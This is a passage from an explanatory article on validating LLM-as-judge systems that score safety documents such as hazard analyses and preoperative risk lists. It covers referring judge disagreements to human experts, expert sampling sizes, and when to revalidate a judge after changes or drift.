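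For hazard analyses, the limit probably depends on the question. Checking one entry against an expert's reference is easier than writing the entry, so a judge might reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. But finding a hazard that an analysis omits is nearly as hard as doing the analysis. A company that wants to know how often its analyses omit hazards should therefore plan for at least half the expert reviews it would need without a judge.

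### Sending documents to people

Statistical corrections leave the individual errors in place, so somebody has to decide which documents a person should read. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, propose a way to do this. Their group, based mainly at the University of York, built an illustrative system for assessing a patient's risks before surgery. One language model plays the anaesthetist and writes a list of risks, while others play specialists such as a cardiologist and write their own. A judge compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's on five weighted measures:

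- coverage of the specialist's risks (30%)
- critical items, which the designers list in advance (30%)
- correctness and specificity (20%)
- whether the lists put the risks in a similar order (10%)
- whether they recommend similar actions (10%)

The severity of an error depends on context. Writing "low oxygen" without the exact reading may be harmless, because the anaesthetist knows what that means for the operation. Leaving out that a patient once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, could be fatal, because high oxygen levels during anaesthesia can damage the lungs of patients who have had the drug.

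The system caps the total score when a list omits a critical item. Suppose the anaesthetist's list includes nine of a specialist's ten risks and is otherwise perfect, but the missing risk is critical. Coverage earns 27 points, the omission limits the critical score to 12, and the other measures earn the full 40. The total of 79 would count as medium agreement, but the cap lowers it to no more than 69, which counts as low agreement and sends the case to a person. The cap works much like making the wet ramp a condition of passing.

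If the anaesthetist and the specialist both miss the bleomycin, their lists match, so the score can be 100 and nobody reviews the case. The critical items may not help, because the judge checks them against extracts that the same models took from the patient's record. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that an error both models miss goes undetected. They also want traceable software, not the judge, to calculate the scores. They report no error rates, so their design still needs testing.

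Kohli's results give some idea of how well referring disagreements to human reviewers would work on harder questions. Of 1,000 items in the first set, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 and wrong on 29 of those. They disagreed on the other 681, where the majority was wrong about 251 times. Referring every disagreement would catch 90% of the panel's errors, but reviewers would have to check 68% of the items and would not see the 29 unanimous errors.

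Software could catch some shared omissions by searching the source documents for a fixed list of dangers, such as "bleomycin" in the full patient record or slopes on a site plan, regardless of what the models wrote. It would miss any danger that nobody had already listed.

For the rest, experts need to review a random sample of documents that every judge approved. They should list the hazards themselves before reading each analysis, or they may miss the same ones it does. If 5% of the approved analyses contain a serious omission that a careful expert would find, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, experts would have to review about 300 analyses and find no serious omissions. Expert review is expensive, but agreement among models can't replace it.

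### When to validate a judge again

A judge needs revalidating before anyone relies on its new scores whenever its model, its rubric or the type of document changes, or a new system starts writing the documents. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate each combination of judge and evaluated model, and Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely from one evaluated model to another.

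Some of these changes take more expert time than others, because an expert grades a particular document against a particular standard, and that grade still applies whichever judge reads the document.

| What changed | What to do before using the judge |
|---|---|
| Judge model or version | Rescore the existing expert-graded set |
| Rubric wording, with the same standard | Rescore the existing set |
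| Rubric standard | Have experts regrade the set, then rescore it |
| Document type or the system that writes it | Have experts grade a new sample |

The expert-graded set needs many bad documents. With only 50 bad documents, a specificity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so a substantial decline could go unnoticed. With 200, the margin is about ±6 points.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how judges with specialised training age, including how well they cope with newer models and unfamiliar questions. Even when the developer changes nothing, a provider may update the judge model, or the documents may gradually change. Rescoring a fixed set of documents helps to tell these apart. If the scores on that set move by more than they normally vary between runs, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores on new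 documents fall, the new documents may be worse, or the judge may be less accurate on them. Experts have to grade some of the new documents to find out which.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A developer who tests for a change every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" statistics, which are designed to remain valid however often someone checks, to test whether the system or the judge has changed. A simpler policy would be to rescore the fixed set monthly with a stricter alarm threshold, and to have experts grade a few random new documents each month.
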